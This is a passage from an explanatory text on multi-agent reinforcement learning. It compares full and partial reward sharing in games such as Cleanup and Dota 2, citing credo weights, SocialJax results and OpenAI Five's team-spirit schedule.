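Another remedy is to leave each agent some of its own reward. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, gave each agent a "credo", a set of three weights that add up to 1. The weights apply to the agent's own reward, its team's average reward and the whole group's average reward. They trained six agents in Cleanup, in three teams of two, with eight runs for each credo:

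| Weight on own / team / group reward | Mean reward per agent | Usual division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 230 | 4 clean, 2 pick apples |
| 0.2 / 0 / 0.8 | 306 | 2 clean, 4 pick apples |
| 0.2 / 0.8 / 0 | 299 | 2 clean, 4 pick apples |
| 0.4 / 0.6 / 0 | 250 | Fewer than 2 clean full time |

Agents that kept a fifth of the weight on their own reward did 33% better than agents with full sharing. Under full sharing, too many agents cleaned. The two pickers brought in enough reward for everyone that the four cleaners never learned to pick, although two more pickers would have raised the total. Sharing with a single teammate worked almost as well as sharing with the whole group. (The division of work comes from one typical run per credo. In the typical run with 0.2 on own reward and 0.8 on the group's, four agents picked about 600 apples each, which would average 400 per agent, so some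 other runs probably went much worse.)

Radke and colleagues suspect that credit assignment becomes harder as more agents share reward. Letting each agent keep some of its own reward could help. When six agents share all reward equally, an apple is worth 0.17 to each agent, whoever picks it. If each agent instead gives a weight of 0.2 to its own reward and 0.8 to the team's average, an apple is worth 0.33 to the agent that picks it and 0.13 to each teammate, so agents can more easily learn to pick apples.

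Partial sharing has no such advantage in the pot game, where players have no skill like picking apples to learn. A player that keeps more of its own reward there only has less incentive to contribute. Partial sharing seems to help when agents also need to learn something that rewards them directly.

Results from SocialJax support this explanation. In Cleanup, Guo and colleagues got the best return with half sharing, where a co-player's reward counts half as much as an agent's own. Those agents cleaned 107 river squares, compared with 110 for agents with the team reward, so their extra return came from better harvesting.

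### Raising the shared part during training

A designer can also start with little sharing and increase it later. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five heroes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a weight $\tau$ called team spirit. If a hero earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero learns from

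$$r_i=(1-\tau)\rho_i+\tau\bar\rho$$

At $\tau=0$ each hero learns from its own reward, and at $\tau=1$ all heroes share rewards equally. OpenAI raised $\tau$ from 0.3 to 1 during training. The stated goal was always the success of the whole team, but a lower $\tau$ made the learning signal less noisy while heroes were first learning to fight.

Short experiments support the low starting point. On a skill scale where random play scores 0 and the version that beat the champions scores 254, a team spirit of 0 gave the fastest progress up to about 125. By 150, a value of 0.5 was ahead. The researchers expected a value of 1 to be best later but did not test this. When they trained the system again, they raised team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8, starting on day 13, and the new version matched the original's skill before team spirit reached 1. They also changed other settings during that run, so it does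 not show how much the schedule helped.

Starting with a low $\tau$ is riskier in a social dilemma than in Dota 2. In the pot game, contributing raises the reward a player learns from only when $\tau$ is above 0.5, so players that start at 0.3 first learn to free ride and then have to unlearn it. In Dota 2, a hero that learns to fight well for its own reward has learned a skill the team needs.

### Where the team reward does well

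Despite these problems, the team reward is usually far better than individual rewards. It gave a higher return in all nine SocialJax games. In five of them (Coins, the three versions of Harvest, and Gift Refinement), it also had the highest mean return of all the settings Guo and colleagues tried. Half sharing had the highest mean return in the other four games, but its lead was large only in Cleanup. It was ahead by 2% in Coop Mining, 4% in Mushrooms and 15% in an arena version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

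The difference between games makes sense. In Harvest, agents have to leave apples unpicked even though their own reward encourages picking them, and in Gift Refinement they have to give tokens away. Keeping some individual reward makes both behaviors harder to learn, but in Cleanup it can help the agents that should be harvesting.

Full sharing also worked when Radke and colleagues had 25 agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs. Agents that shared reward across the whole group learned to cooperate with everyone. Each agent made only one choice per round, so it had much less to learn than in Cleanup. However, full sharing doesn't always work even in small teams, as the pairs that Wei and colleagues trained in Cleanup showed.

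The choice of algorithm also matters, and none of those tested does well in every game. Guo and colleagues also trained agents with a central critic that sees every agent's observations. These agents did well in Cleanup and Mushrooms, but did worse than independent learners with the same team reward in Gift Refinement and one version of Harvest. Value decomposition clearly beat independent learners in the two-agent games of 2017, but in SocialJax's seven-agent Cleanup its count of cleaned squares was only 14, against 110 for independent learners with the team reward.

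Most of these remedies also need one designer to control the whole team's training. OpenAI Five's heroes were five copies of one network, so sharing their rewards and observations during training was easy. A company whose agent works alongside other companies' agents cannot use a central critic or value decomposition for the group, or set the other agents' team spirit. It could still give its agent a record of the agent's own actions, as Malenfant and Richards did.
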